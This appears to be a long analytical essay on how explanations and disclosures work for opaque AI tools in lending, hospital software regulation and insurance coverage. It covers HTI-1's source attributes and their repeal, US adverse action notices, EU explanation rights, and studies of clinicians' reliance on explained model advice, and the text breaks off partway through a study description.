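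A bank gets slow and incomplete feedback on its loan model. A borrower may take years to default, and if the model rejects someone who would have repaid, the bank never finds out. The model could underestimate how likely a whole group of applicants is to repay, even if its predictions for accepted borrowers are accurate. Comparing predictions with outcomes is the main alternative to understanding how a model works, but it is least informative about the applicants the model rejects.

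Opaque credit models can still have real benefits. A developer told Evite and colleagues about a black-box model that used information such as cash machine use and app logins to offer credit cards. The developer said the bank's card business grew by 40 per cent without exceeding the level of risk the bank was willing to take. A traditional scorecard might have wrongly refused some of the new customers. But this is one developer's account, and it does not show that the bank needed an opaque model to get these results.

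A bank may not have to give up much accuracy to use a credit-scoring model it can understand. Evite and colleagues cite research in which some interpretable credit models performed very well with little loss of accuracy, and the FSB suggests choosing a more explainable model when a complex one does not perform significantly better. Before approving the several hundred trees, the bank could ask its developers to build the best interpretable model they can and compare the two. If the difference were small, choosing the interpretable model would save the bank's validators a lot of work and give its loan officers reasons they could check themselves.

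## What hospitals and clinicians are told about the tools they buy

A large bank has validators who can send a model back to its developers, but a hospital that buys a sepsis tool may have nobody in that position, because the vendor trained and tested the model before hospital staff saw it. What the staff learn about the model depends on what the vendor chooses or is required to disclose. Since January 2025, vendors of certified records software in the United States have had to give users standard facts about each predictive tool they supply. The government is ending that requirement on 28 December 2026, and much of the dispute over its decision has been about who was supposed to read these facts.

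### From the vendor to the nurse

When a hospital wants to add a sepsis score to its electronic records, the vendor knows far more about the score than the hospital does. The vendor knows whose records it used for training, how it defined sepsis, and which patients the score did badly for in testing. The hospital's purchasing team or AI committee can ask about all this, but the vendor may treat some of the answers as trade secrets.

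After the hospital buys the score, a few of its staff activate it. The federal criteria in *Decision support interventions* (2025) require certified software to let "a limited set of identified users" activate such tools. The document comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that runs the certification programme. The people who have to respond to an alert are therefore often not the ones who activated it.

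Before the alert goes live, the hospital can measure how well the score works on its own patients, which the vendor cannot tell it. Staff can run the score for a few weeks without showing it to anyone, then compare the results with which patients turned out to have sepsis. The University of Michigan has reported that how well Epic's sepsis model predicts depends on factors that differ between hospitals, so a vendor's test results may not hold everywhere.

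A score that recognises sepsis equally well everywhere can still produce a much higher share of false alerts where sepsis is rarer. Suppose a score catches 80 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other patients. In an emergency department where 60 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises 48 correct alerts and 94 false ones, so about one alert in three is correct. On a ward where 10 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, or about one correct alert in 13. The vendor's figures are accurate in both places, but a nurse on the ward needs to know the one-in-13 figure, and somebody at the hospital has to work it out.

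The nurse sees a score and perhaps a few contributing factors. The vendor's test results and any local ones usually stay with the committee or the IT department. If a local test found that the score often missed sepsis in patients having chemotherapy, nurses on the cancer ward would need to know, but they would find out only if someone decided to tell them.

### What Californian hospitals relied on

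In August 2022, California's attorney general began an inquiry into how hospitals dealt with racial and ethnic disparities when they used commercial decision-making tools. In a letter to the federal government about the initial findings, the California Department of Justice (2026) said that hospitals in the state regularly used these tools for purposes ranging from medical treatment to managing revenue, and that many of the hospitals it questioned reported the same problems.

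The hospitals relied on the vendor's own assessment that its tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the vendor had modelled the data, and said that important information was often proprietary. Some had removed race from the data or anonymized it, but they did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

That check matters because a model can discriminate without using race. The letter cites a 2019 study in *Science* of a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used the cost of patients' past healthcare to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care and so tended to cost less, which made them look healthier than equally ill white patients. A hospital would be more likely to notice this problem if the vendor had disclosed that the model predicted cost.

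The attorney general wrote the letter to defend the federal disclosure rule, and it does not include how many hospitals took part or how many gave each answer. It is therefore good evidence that some hospitals bought tools largely on trust, but it cannot be used to estimate what share did so or how many tested their tools locally. The inquiry also began more than two years before the rule required vendors to disclose anything, so the answers probably describe the problem the rule was meant to solve.

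### What vendors had to disclose

The rule is called HTI-1, after its series title, "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability". ONC published it in January 2024 and gave vendors until the end of that year to comply. It covered any technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis that supports a decision. This definition applied regardless of how risky the tool was, as the law firm DLA Piper noted in *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023).

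Vendors had to supply 31 facts, called source attributes, for each predictive tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the rule's repeal. People also call this list a model card or compare it to the nutrition label on food. The table groups the main kinds of attributes, based on that post, the California letter and the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association. The questions in the last column are examples.

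| Kind of fact | What the vendor had to state | What a hospital buying a sepsis score could check |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who developed the tool and who paid for it | Does the funder gain from a particular result? |
| Purpose | The output, the intended use, patients and users, and uses that are out of scope | Is the score meant for children? |
| Inputs | Use of demographic data, social circumstances and health status | Does the score use race or age? |
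| Development | Descriptions of the training and test data | Do those patients resemble ours? |
| Risks | Known risks and limits | Which patients should staff take extra care with? |
| Testing | How the vendor validated the tool and how well it performed | How many cases does it miss, and how many alerts are false? |
| Upkeep | How the vendor would maintain and monitor the tool | Who will notice if the score gets worse? |

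Simpler tools that apply published medical evidence, such as a reminder based on a treatment guideline, also needed attributes, including a citation of that evidence. Vendors also had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, maintain documentation and carry out annual reviews.

These facts describe the whole tool, so they could help a nurse decide how much to trust the score in general but could not explain a single alert.

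Vendors also did not have to put this information beside the alert. HIMSS notes that they had to give users a plain-language description, but could display it directly, let users click through to it or link to a separate page. A link that takes several clicks to find would probably satisfy the rule, but few nurses would follow it during a shift.

According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, however, the disclosures would let "clinical users" assess algorithms for fairness, appropriateness, validity, effectiveness and safety. To judge whether the invented sepsis score was valid on their ward, a nurse would need to find its error rates, learn how common sepsis is there and do the calculation above, which is a lot to do while a patient waits. A hospital committee could do this once and tell the staff the result.

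### Why the government proposed to remove the label

On 29 December 2025, ASTP/ONC published *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* in the Federal Register, a proposed rule (HTI-5) that would abolish the source attributes and the risk-management duties. The proposal gave several reasons.

The best-known reason came from developers of certified software, who had to comply. They had reported that most clinical users "lack the time or technical background to engage with source attribute ..." during care. The proposal cites an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents developers of electronic health records. The agency added that it had "no publicly available evidence" that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. It also knew of no public evidence that the disclosures had improved care, for instance by leading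 a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals and clinicians decide whether to use a tool.

In HTI-1, the agency had estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now believed that such benefits were not appearing. Developers had complained that the duties applied to them but not to other technology companies selling similar AI, and the agency admitted that it lacked the power to treat all such products alike. Finally, it argued that the duties were burdensome and held back innovation, and that removing them would comply with a January 2025 executive order on American leadership in AI.

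The claim about clinicians is plausible because it fits what researchers have found about explanations on hospital screens. But it comes from a trade association whose members wanted fewer duties, in a letter written less than four months after hospitals first received the disclosures. The lack of public evidence also shows little, because any record of who opened a source attribute would probably be in the software logs of vendors and hospitals, which have little reason to publish it. The benefits were forecast over ten years, so one year is very early to give up on them.

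In its proposal, the agency also used developers' descriptions of what clinical users do during care to draw a conclusion about hospitals deciding whether to buy or activate a tool. That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a hospital's AI committee may read the whole label before approving a purchase even if nurses never open it.

### Why hospitals and California objected

TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the agency received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal, which covered much besides AI. The American Hospital Association (2026), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, asked the agency to keep the disclosures. Hospitals had told the association that the requirement was one of the few transparency standards that helped them buy and introduce AI tools. The association also argued that the "black box" nature of algorithms was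 one of the main barriers to adopting AI, and that staff needed the disclosed information to trust the tools and keep patients safe.

This objection carries some weight because the association welcomed many of the proposal's other cuts and so was not defending regulation in general. However, it gave no example of a hospital that had rejected or changed a tool because of a source attribute. Such an example would have answered the agency's strongest point.

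According to TechTarget, the Medical Group Management Association, which represents doctors' practices, argued that practices would be left to assess vendors' AI tools themselves and take on inappropriate risk. A small practice is even less likely than a hospital to employ someone who can assess these tools.

California's attorney general answered each of the proposal's reasons. The response to the claim that nobody used the disclosures cited hospitals' complaints that they could not see inside vendors' models. It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a partnership of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90 per cent of more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important. The coalition had since introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.

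This evidence shows that people want the information, but not that they read it. Members of a coalition for responsible AI probably also value transparency more than most buyers do. The 36 health systems are better evidence because they adopted a model card, but the letter does not describe what they did with it.

The attorney general also argued that if some providers found model cards hard to use, the government could improve them instead of abolishing them. He rejected the complaint about unequal treatment as a "lowest common denominator" theory, because nearly all hospitals use certified software, so its standards affect the whole market. He added that the proposal accounted for the burden on developers but not on hospitals, which would have to find out the same facts in some other way.

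### What the final rule changed

The final version of HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes the source attributes for both kinds of tool and the risk-management duties for predictive ones. National Law Review reports that ONC dropped many of its other plans after objections. The agency had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14, and it kept the privacy and security criteria that the hospital association had also defended.

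The reasons in the final rule only partly overlap with those in the proposal. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of commenters on the label had opposed removing it. Some had pointed out that its real readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead with the removal.

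The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted "a number of recommendations" from the association and others, though its statement did not mention source attributes. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that developers will have more time to support the specific needs of hospitals and doctors. Hospitals are unlikely to pay less as a result, however. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) quotes ONC's assumption that developers will invest their savings in innovation "rather than directly reduce costs on their end users". The health department estimates that the whole rule will save about $1.55 billion.

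### Unread, or given to the wrong reader?

If clinicians rarely opened the source attributes, one possible explanation is that the information was useless. Another is that it was useful to someone other than a nurse in the middle of a shift. Counting how often clinicians clicked on the link would not distinguish between the two.

The second explanation fits the contents of the label better. Most of the 31 facts matter when a hospital chooses a tool, decides where to switch it on or checks whether it still works. A nurse who learns that the training data came from younger patients cannot cancel the purchase, and it would not make sense for every nurse to read a description of that data before answering an alert. Similarly, a pharmacist might read the technical documents for a new drug so that ward staff need only a dose and a short list of warnings, and nobody would see a problem in the ward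 staff not reading the documents themselves.

This does not prove that the label worked for purchasing teams. The hospital association says it did but gives no figures, and a vendor could fill in all 31 fields with statements too vague to be useful. The label also depended on vendors being honest about their own products, and a misleading label could make a hospital that read it carefully more confident in a bad tool. California's letter mentions a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI company he accused of making false claims to providers.

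A better test would compare hospitals whose committees used the disclosures with those whose committees did not, looking at which tools they bought, how they set them up and how many they switched off. It would also check whether committees passed anything on to the wards. The agency found no published research on these questions after one year, but that is weak evidence about what the answers would have been.

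Any label is also limited because it describes the tool before the hospital uses it. Nonalgorithmic contrasts the label with records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments before the programme pays for them. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and human clinical review raised the figure to 84 per cent, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI did not. The AI was not necessarily wrong each time, since it may have passed unclear requests to a person to decide. No description of training data could have supplied this result, which became public only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

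### What vendors must still explain

From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them, preferably in the contract. ONC says that removing a criterion does not require developers to remove the feature, so some vendors may keep supplying a model card. But the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange, an industry body, warned that developers might gradually drop features that certification no longer requires. A large hospital network can probably make a model card a condition of sale, while a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

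The label also helped hospitals meet a legal duty. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. HTI-1 required vendors to state which demographic data a tool used. Hospitals will still have this duty when the certification rules no longer require vendors to disclose that information.

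The FDA, the other safeguard ONC mentioned, does not review every tool. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must, among other things, let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA issued new guidance on such software in 2026, but only Congress can change this condition because it is in the statute.

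Some tools meet the condition easily. If software suggests a lower dose of a drug because a patient's kidney function is below a published limit, the doctor can check the test result and the limit and reach the same conclusion. A sepsis score from a neural network is much harder to review. The nurse can confirm that the patient has a fast heartbeat and a high lactate level, but cannot tell how the network combined these with dozens of other inputs, or whether they are the real reasons for the score. If a list of contributing factors counts as the "basis" of a recommendation, a vendor could meet the condition with an explanation that clinicians cannot check at the bedside.

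Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, so tools that show radiologists heat maps generally need FDA authorisation. Buyers may still get little evidence of how a tool performs in use. In a review that Fotopoulos and colleagues cite, few authorised radiology devices had been tested on new cases.

The exemption has the same weakness as the source attributes. It depends on whether a clinician could review the basis of a recommendation, not on whether they have time to. A doctor planning treatment for next week might have time to read the evidence behind a suggestion, but a nurse responding to a sepsis alert has to decide within minutes.

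## What refused borrowers and patients are told

US lenders send refused applicants a short letter or message, called an adverse action notice, that gives the principal reasons for the refusal. Lenders send these notices whether or not they are interested in explainability research, so credit is the clearest case of explanations in routine use.

### How a lender produces the reasons

Two federal laws govern the notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to give its reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when the lender has used a credit report. According to the Federal Reserve Board (2011), the lender must then disclose the credit score it used, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that hurt the score. It must also tell applicants that they can get a free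 copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it.

The lender generally has 30 days to respond. It can either send its reasons or tell applicants they have a right to request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Some applicants will therefore get no reasons unless they ask.

Suppose a bank refuses credit cards to applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 0.10. Its approved customers average 0.04, and one applicant scores 0.31. The bank's software divides the 0.27 gap among the model's inputs, perhaps with SHAP, and picks out the ones that raised the risk most. The regulations also let the bank compare the applicant with people who only just passed or with the average applicant, and the choice of reference group can change which inputs the software picks out.

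The bank then translates the inputs into reason codes, short standard phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports that lenders often automate this step, but someone must first decide which inputs belong under which phrase. Some reasons come from outside the model. For example, if the bank turns down everyone with a bankruptcy on their record, it has to give that rule as a reason.

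Finally, the bank sends the applicant a few of these phrases. Regulation B sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB advises in its official commentary that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

Under Regulation B, a lender cannot merely tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards, according to a passage quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, as *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* points out. For example, one of the regulation's sample reasons is "length of employment". An applicant who reads this will probably guess that more time in the job would help, but cannot tell whether the bank wanted another six months or another five years.

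Broad phrases are often easier to understand than the names of a model's variables. According to Blattner and Spiess, lenders use them partly to reduce regulatory uncertainty and to avoid revealing how they assess applicants.

### How grouping decides the main reason

Translation is harder when many of a model's inputs measure nearly the same thing. Suppose that a missed payment added 0.10 to the applicant's risk, a short credit history added 0.02, and five variables about credit card use added 0.03 each, or 0.15 in total. The bank can rank all seven inputs separately, or it can add up the five card-use variables first.

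| Place | Inputs listed singly | Inputs grouped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payment (0.10) | Card use (0.15) |
| 2 | Share of card limit in use (0.03) | Missed payment (0.10) |
| 3 | Total card balance (0.03) | Short credit history (0.02) |
| 4 | Number of cards near their limit (0.03) | |

Both lists are accurate, but they suggest different actions. An applicant who sees the missed payment first may decide to wait until it matters less, while one who sees card use first may start paying off the cards. Three of the four entries in the single list are also about card use, and the short credit history is left out.

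Grouping can also hide the missed payment. If it was on a credit card, the bank could put all six variables under "credit card history", with a total of 0.25. The applicant would then not learn that the bank had counted a missed payment, and would have no particular reason to check whether the record of it was a mistake.

Lenders also group inputs in older, simpler models, but Blattner and Spiess ask how much more information is lost when a lender reduces 100, 1,000 or 10,000 inputs to four reasons. The notice does not mention the grouping, so an applicant cannot tell from it how much was lost.

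### What binds lenders now

The CFPB published two circulars about refusals by complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even when complex algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the bureau's own sample form when the listed reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough. The form has 23 reasons and one open-ended option, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials*. A lender that refused someone because of where they shop, for example, would have to write that in.

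The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. The official commentary, as quoted by the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), requires them to disclose "the actual reasons for denial" even if applicants may not see how a factor relates to their creditworthiness. A bank that uses a neural network therefore has the same duty to give reasons as one that uses a scorecard.

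Lenders no longer have clear CFPB advice to check their explanation software, though. In the 2022 circular, the CFPB had reminded them to validate the accuracy of explanations that only approximate a model, as LIME and most uses of SHAP do. A lender that sends inaccurate reasons still breaks the rule.

The bureau's final rule of April 2026 amended Regulation B to remove liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists no change to the notice duty among the rule's core changes, so lenders should still have to tell refused applicants why.

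An applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its data. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The article notes that a borrower refused over their rental history can ask for a free copy and dispute it if it came from a credit-reporting company, but may not have these rights if the lender collected it some other way.

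States can add their own rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado has adopted AI rules that also cover the period after a lender makes a loan.

### How well the reasons match the model

Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit that studies financial technology, to test tools that explain lending decisions. They used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build four models: a logistic regression, a small neural network, a large neural network and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. The large neural network and the XGBoost model used hundreds of inputs. The researchers then selected 3,000 credit card applicants whom the XGBoost model would have refused.

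Five technology companies used their own tools to name the four factors that counted most against each applicant. The researchers added four versions of the freely available SHAP and LIME software. Nobody knew the true reasons for the models' predictions, so the researchers devised two indirect tests.

In the first test, the researchers looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named factors. If those factors drove the refusal, the model should usually refuse that applicant too. In the second, they improved the four factors and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They also ran both tests with four factors chosen at random.

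| How the tool chose the four factors | Look-alikes approved, logistic regression | Look-alikes approved, complex models | Refused applicants approved after the factors improved, complex models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 9% | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 18% | 28% | 3% |
| Random choice | 27% | 33% | 2% |

For the complex models, the best SHAP tools identified factors clearly related to the refusal, but LIME did little better than chance.

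Two of the SHAP tools were programmed to pick the four inputs with the largest effects on the risk, whether they raised or lowered it. Such a tool might list ten years in the same job as a reason for refusing someone, even if it had lowered their risk by 0.08. With the complex models, 15 to 24 per cent of the look-alikes for these two tools were approved, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for the tools that picked only the largest increases.

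Even good tools often identified different factors. For the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools had an average of 1.8 factors out of four in common. The overlap rose to 2.3 when the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 broader kinds, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, and to 3.1 when they sorted them into only four types of loan. The improvement is encouraging because lenders also group inputs before they write to applicants, but broader categories always make overlap more likely, and with only four it is almost unavoidable.

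The reasons also depended on the model. When the same kind of SHAP tool explained the XGBoost model and the large neural network, only about 30 per cent of the factors overlapped. Someone refused by two lenders with the same credit record might receive mostly different reasons, and each list could be accurate for the model it explained.

These results support using some explanation tools for adverse action notices, but they do not establish that the finished notices are accurate. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some of the inputs' names, so they could not test the translation into reason codes, where grouping can change the main reason. The models had also been tested much less than a lender's real ones.

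### Whether applicants can act on the reasons

US law does not require a notice to contain advice, but many applicants will read the notice as advice. The applicant in the invented example might see "card use" at the top of the list and pay off every card. Even if this removed the full 0.15, the predicted risk would be 0.16 and the bank would refuse again.

Blattner and Spiess asked the companies to find changes that would get each of the 3,000 applicants approved within a year. They asked for no more than about four changes per person, but allowed more if a company's method needed them. They also supplied figures on how much people's credit records typically change in a year.

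For the logistic regression, the companies proposed an average of eight changes, which would have got 80 per cent of applicants approved. For the large neural network, they proposed an average of 137 changes, which would have got 27 per cent approved. One company's method worked for 98 per cent of applicants refused by the XGBoost model, but it required an average of 235 changes per person. The least successful method for that model required four changes and worked for 7 per cent.

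Many of the suggestions were also unrealistic. On average, 43 per cent of the changes proposed for the large neural network were bigger than any the researchers found in a year of real records. Smaller changes may not work as planned either, since someone told to reduce their card balances might do it by taking out a personal loan.

The complex models base each prediction on hundreds of inputs, so changing four of them usually does little. Some of these inputs would change together in real life, so a few changes could have more effect than in the test. Blattner and Spiess warn against treating their results as an argument against complex models, because a simple model may leave out many of the ways a person could become a safer borrower. That is a fair point, but an applicant who wants to know what to do next is still better off with the simple model.

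This simulation tested whether the suggested changes would alter a model's decision. It involved no applicants, so it did not measure whether people understand their notices or act on them. To find out, researchers could send refused applicants different versions of the notice and record how many could explain the reasons, dispute an error or later get a loan.

### The European right to an explanation

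In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions made solely by automated means and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the Court of Justice have clarified how these rules apply to credit.

The first, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), concerned a German credit agency that supplied a score to a lender, which then refused a loan. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. Since the lender did not know how the score worked, this could have left the applicant with no explanation from either company. In December 2023, the Court ruled that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

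*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

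The credit agency had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much to disclose.

On paper, this is more demanding than the US rule, because a European company has to explain how it used someone's data as well as name the factors. But a US applicant is entitled to a notice after every refusal, whereas a European one may have to request the explanation and then go to court to get it. The Court's suggestion is also difficult to apply to a model with hundreds of inputs because, as Blattner and Spiess found, there may be no short and realistic list of changes that would have led to approval.

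Companies also get little technical guidance. For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design about how explanations help people challenge decisions by public bodies. The researchers note that European legislation often doesn't specify whether an explanation should cover one decision or the whole system, or whether it should come before or after the decision. A bank's developers have to settle these questions before they can build explanations into a system.

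Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including credit scoring. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply even if a person made the final decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties, the first of them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not one of those duties, but it may have little practical effect until they apply.

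### What patients are told when an insurer refuses to pay

A prediction can also affect patients who never see it. nH Predict, a tool from a company owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth, estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. Private insurers that run Medicare plans have used it to help manage stays in nursing homes.

Suppose an 80-year-old is recovering from a broken hip in a nursing home, and the tool predicts a stay of 17 days. If the insurer decides to stop paying, it sends a notice with the date coverage will end and instructions for appealing. The patient gets a fuller explanation after starting a fast appeal. That explanation describes the patient's condition and the coverage rules, so the family may never find out that software predicted the discharge date.

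The patient or a representative can ask an independent reviewer to look at the case. The reviewer considers whether the patient still needs the care, which depends on medical records rather than on how nH Predict works. The patient can therefore win without an explanation of the model. This is an advantage over refused borrowers, who generally have no outside reviewer to reconsider the whole application. But the patient has to appeal within days, while ill, and may have to pay for the nursing home if the appeal fails.

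Families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that the company used the nH Predict tool to override doctors and that the tool had an error rate of 90 per cent, based on how often patients won their appeals. UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions. In February 2025, without ruling on whether the allegations were true, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims. The judge allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed because the insurer's documents promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions.

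The 90 per cent success rate on appeal is weak evidence about the tool, because the lawsuit also claimed that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 successes. We can infer very little from them about the other 9,980 patients, especially since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate is also worrying because a right to contest a decision protects few people if hardly anyone uses it.

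In February 2024, Medicare's administrators told insurers that they could not end coverage based only on a predicted length of stay. But a patient who does not know about the prediction cannot easily check whether the insurer followed this rule.

### Did the law make the difference in credit?

Lenders probably would not explain refusals so consistently if the law did not require it. They might still explain some to keep customers, but they have good reasons to disclose as little as possible, including competition and the risk that applicants will game the system. The Dutch bank that showed its own mortgage staff only traffic-light colours was worried about gaming. The legal duty has also created a market for explanations, since most of the companies in the FinRegLab study can supply lenders with the factors behind a refusal.

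A legal duty to disclose information does not always have this effect, as the dispute over source attributes in hospitals showed. The credit rule is more specific about who must receive the information and when. A lender that refuses an applicant must notify them by a deadline, and the reasons concern that applicant. Early scorecards also made the rule easy to follow, so the law may have worked partly because it arrived before models became complicated.

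In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) doubt that such duties do much to help the people affected. They argue that legal duties to give reasons have four purposes: to improve decisions, to let people challenge them, to respect people as independent agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. A judge who must write down reasons may think harder about the case, but a model makes the same prediction whether or not software explains it afterwards. The three researchers think machine-made explanations mainly strengthen the decision-maker's authority, by making people more willing to accept the result. This could do harm if the explanation is persuasive but wrong.

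The argument is strong for explanations that a company adds to a finished model, but in lending the duty to give reasons also affects the people who build the model. Blattner and Spiess report that developers may start from the explanations they will have to give and work backwards. Some restrict the model so that, for example, a higher income can never raise the predicted risk. The duty can therefore improve decisions, even though it does not lead to closer consideration of each applicant.

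Notices can also help people challenge a refusal without understanding the model. An applicant who reads "missed payment" but has never missed one can order their credit report and dispute the entry. To do this, the applicant mostly needs the lender to name the right piece of data. Reason codes are much less useful to someone whose record is accurate and who wants to know how to get approved next time.

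The law has made explanations routine in credit, but gives outsiders few ways to check whether those explanations are any good. A 2023 rule would have required lenders to tell the CFPB why they refused credit to small businesses, allowing regulators to compare the reasons across many refusals. In May 2026 the bureau dropped those reasons from the data it will collect, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*.

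## What explanations do to professional judgement

A nurse or loan officer sees an explanation while there is still time to decide differently, unlike a refused applicant, who reads the reasons after the bank has decided. Explanations are meant to produce appropriate reliance, in which professionals follow a model when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this with clinicians many times, with inconsistent results.

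### How trust can rise without improving decisions

Suppose a doctor uses a model to decide whether patients have pneumonia, and the model is right in 80 of 100 cases. The doctor follows it in 90 per cent of the cases it gets right, which makes 72 correct decisions. Of the 20 cases it gets wrong, the doctor follows it in 60 per cent and overrides it in the other eight. Overriding a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, so the doctor is right in 80 cases altogether.

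The hospital then adds an explanation that makes the model more convincing. The doctor now follows 95 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers followed | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 84 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

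The doctor trusts the model more and agrees with it more often, but is still right in 80 cases. Someone who always followed the model would also be right in 80, so the doctor's judgement adds nothing to the total either way.

If the model is right in a share p of cases, and the doctor follows a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, the doctor's accuracy is

$$pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

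Whether the same change in behaviour helps or harms therefore depends on how accurate the model is. If the model were right in 95 of 100 cases, the explanation would raise the doctor's score from about 88 to 91, but if the model were right in only 60, the score would fall from 70 to 65.

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about their attitude to a model, and agreement by checking how often people follow its recommendations. Trust, agreement and accuracy don't always rise and fall together. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), most participants were nurses. On average, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected about one in six of the right ones. With a model that is right in 80 of 100 cases,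 those rates would produce about 77 correct decisions, compared with 80 from following the model every time.

### An experiment with deliberately biased models

In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model that is systematically wrong. 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

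Each clinician was meant to assess two patients without AI and six with a model's advice. Three of those six came with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. Malcom and Smith describe one biased model in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. It gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heat maps marked irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density.

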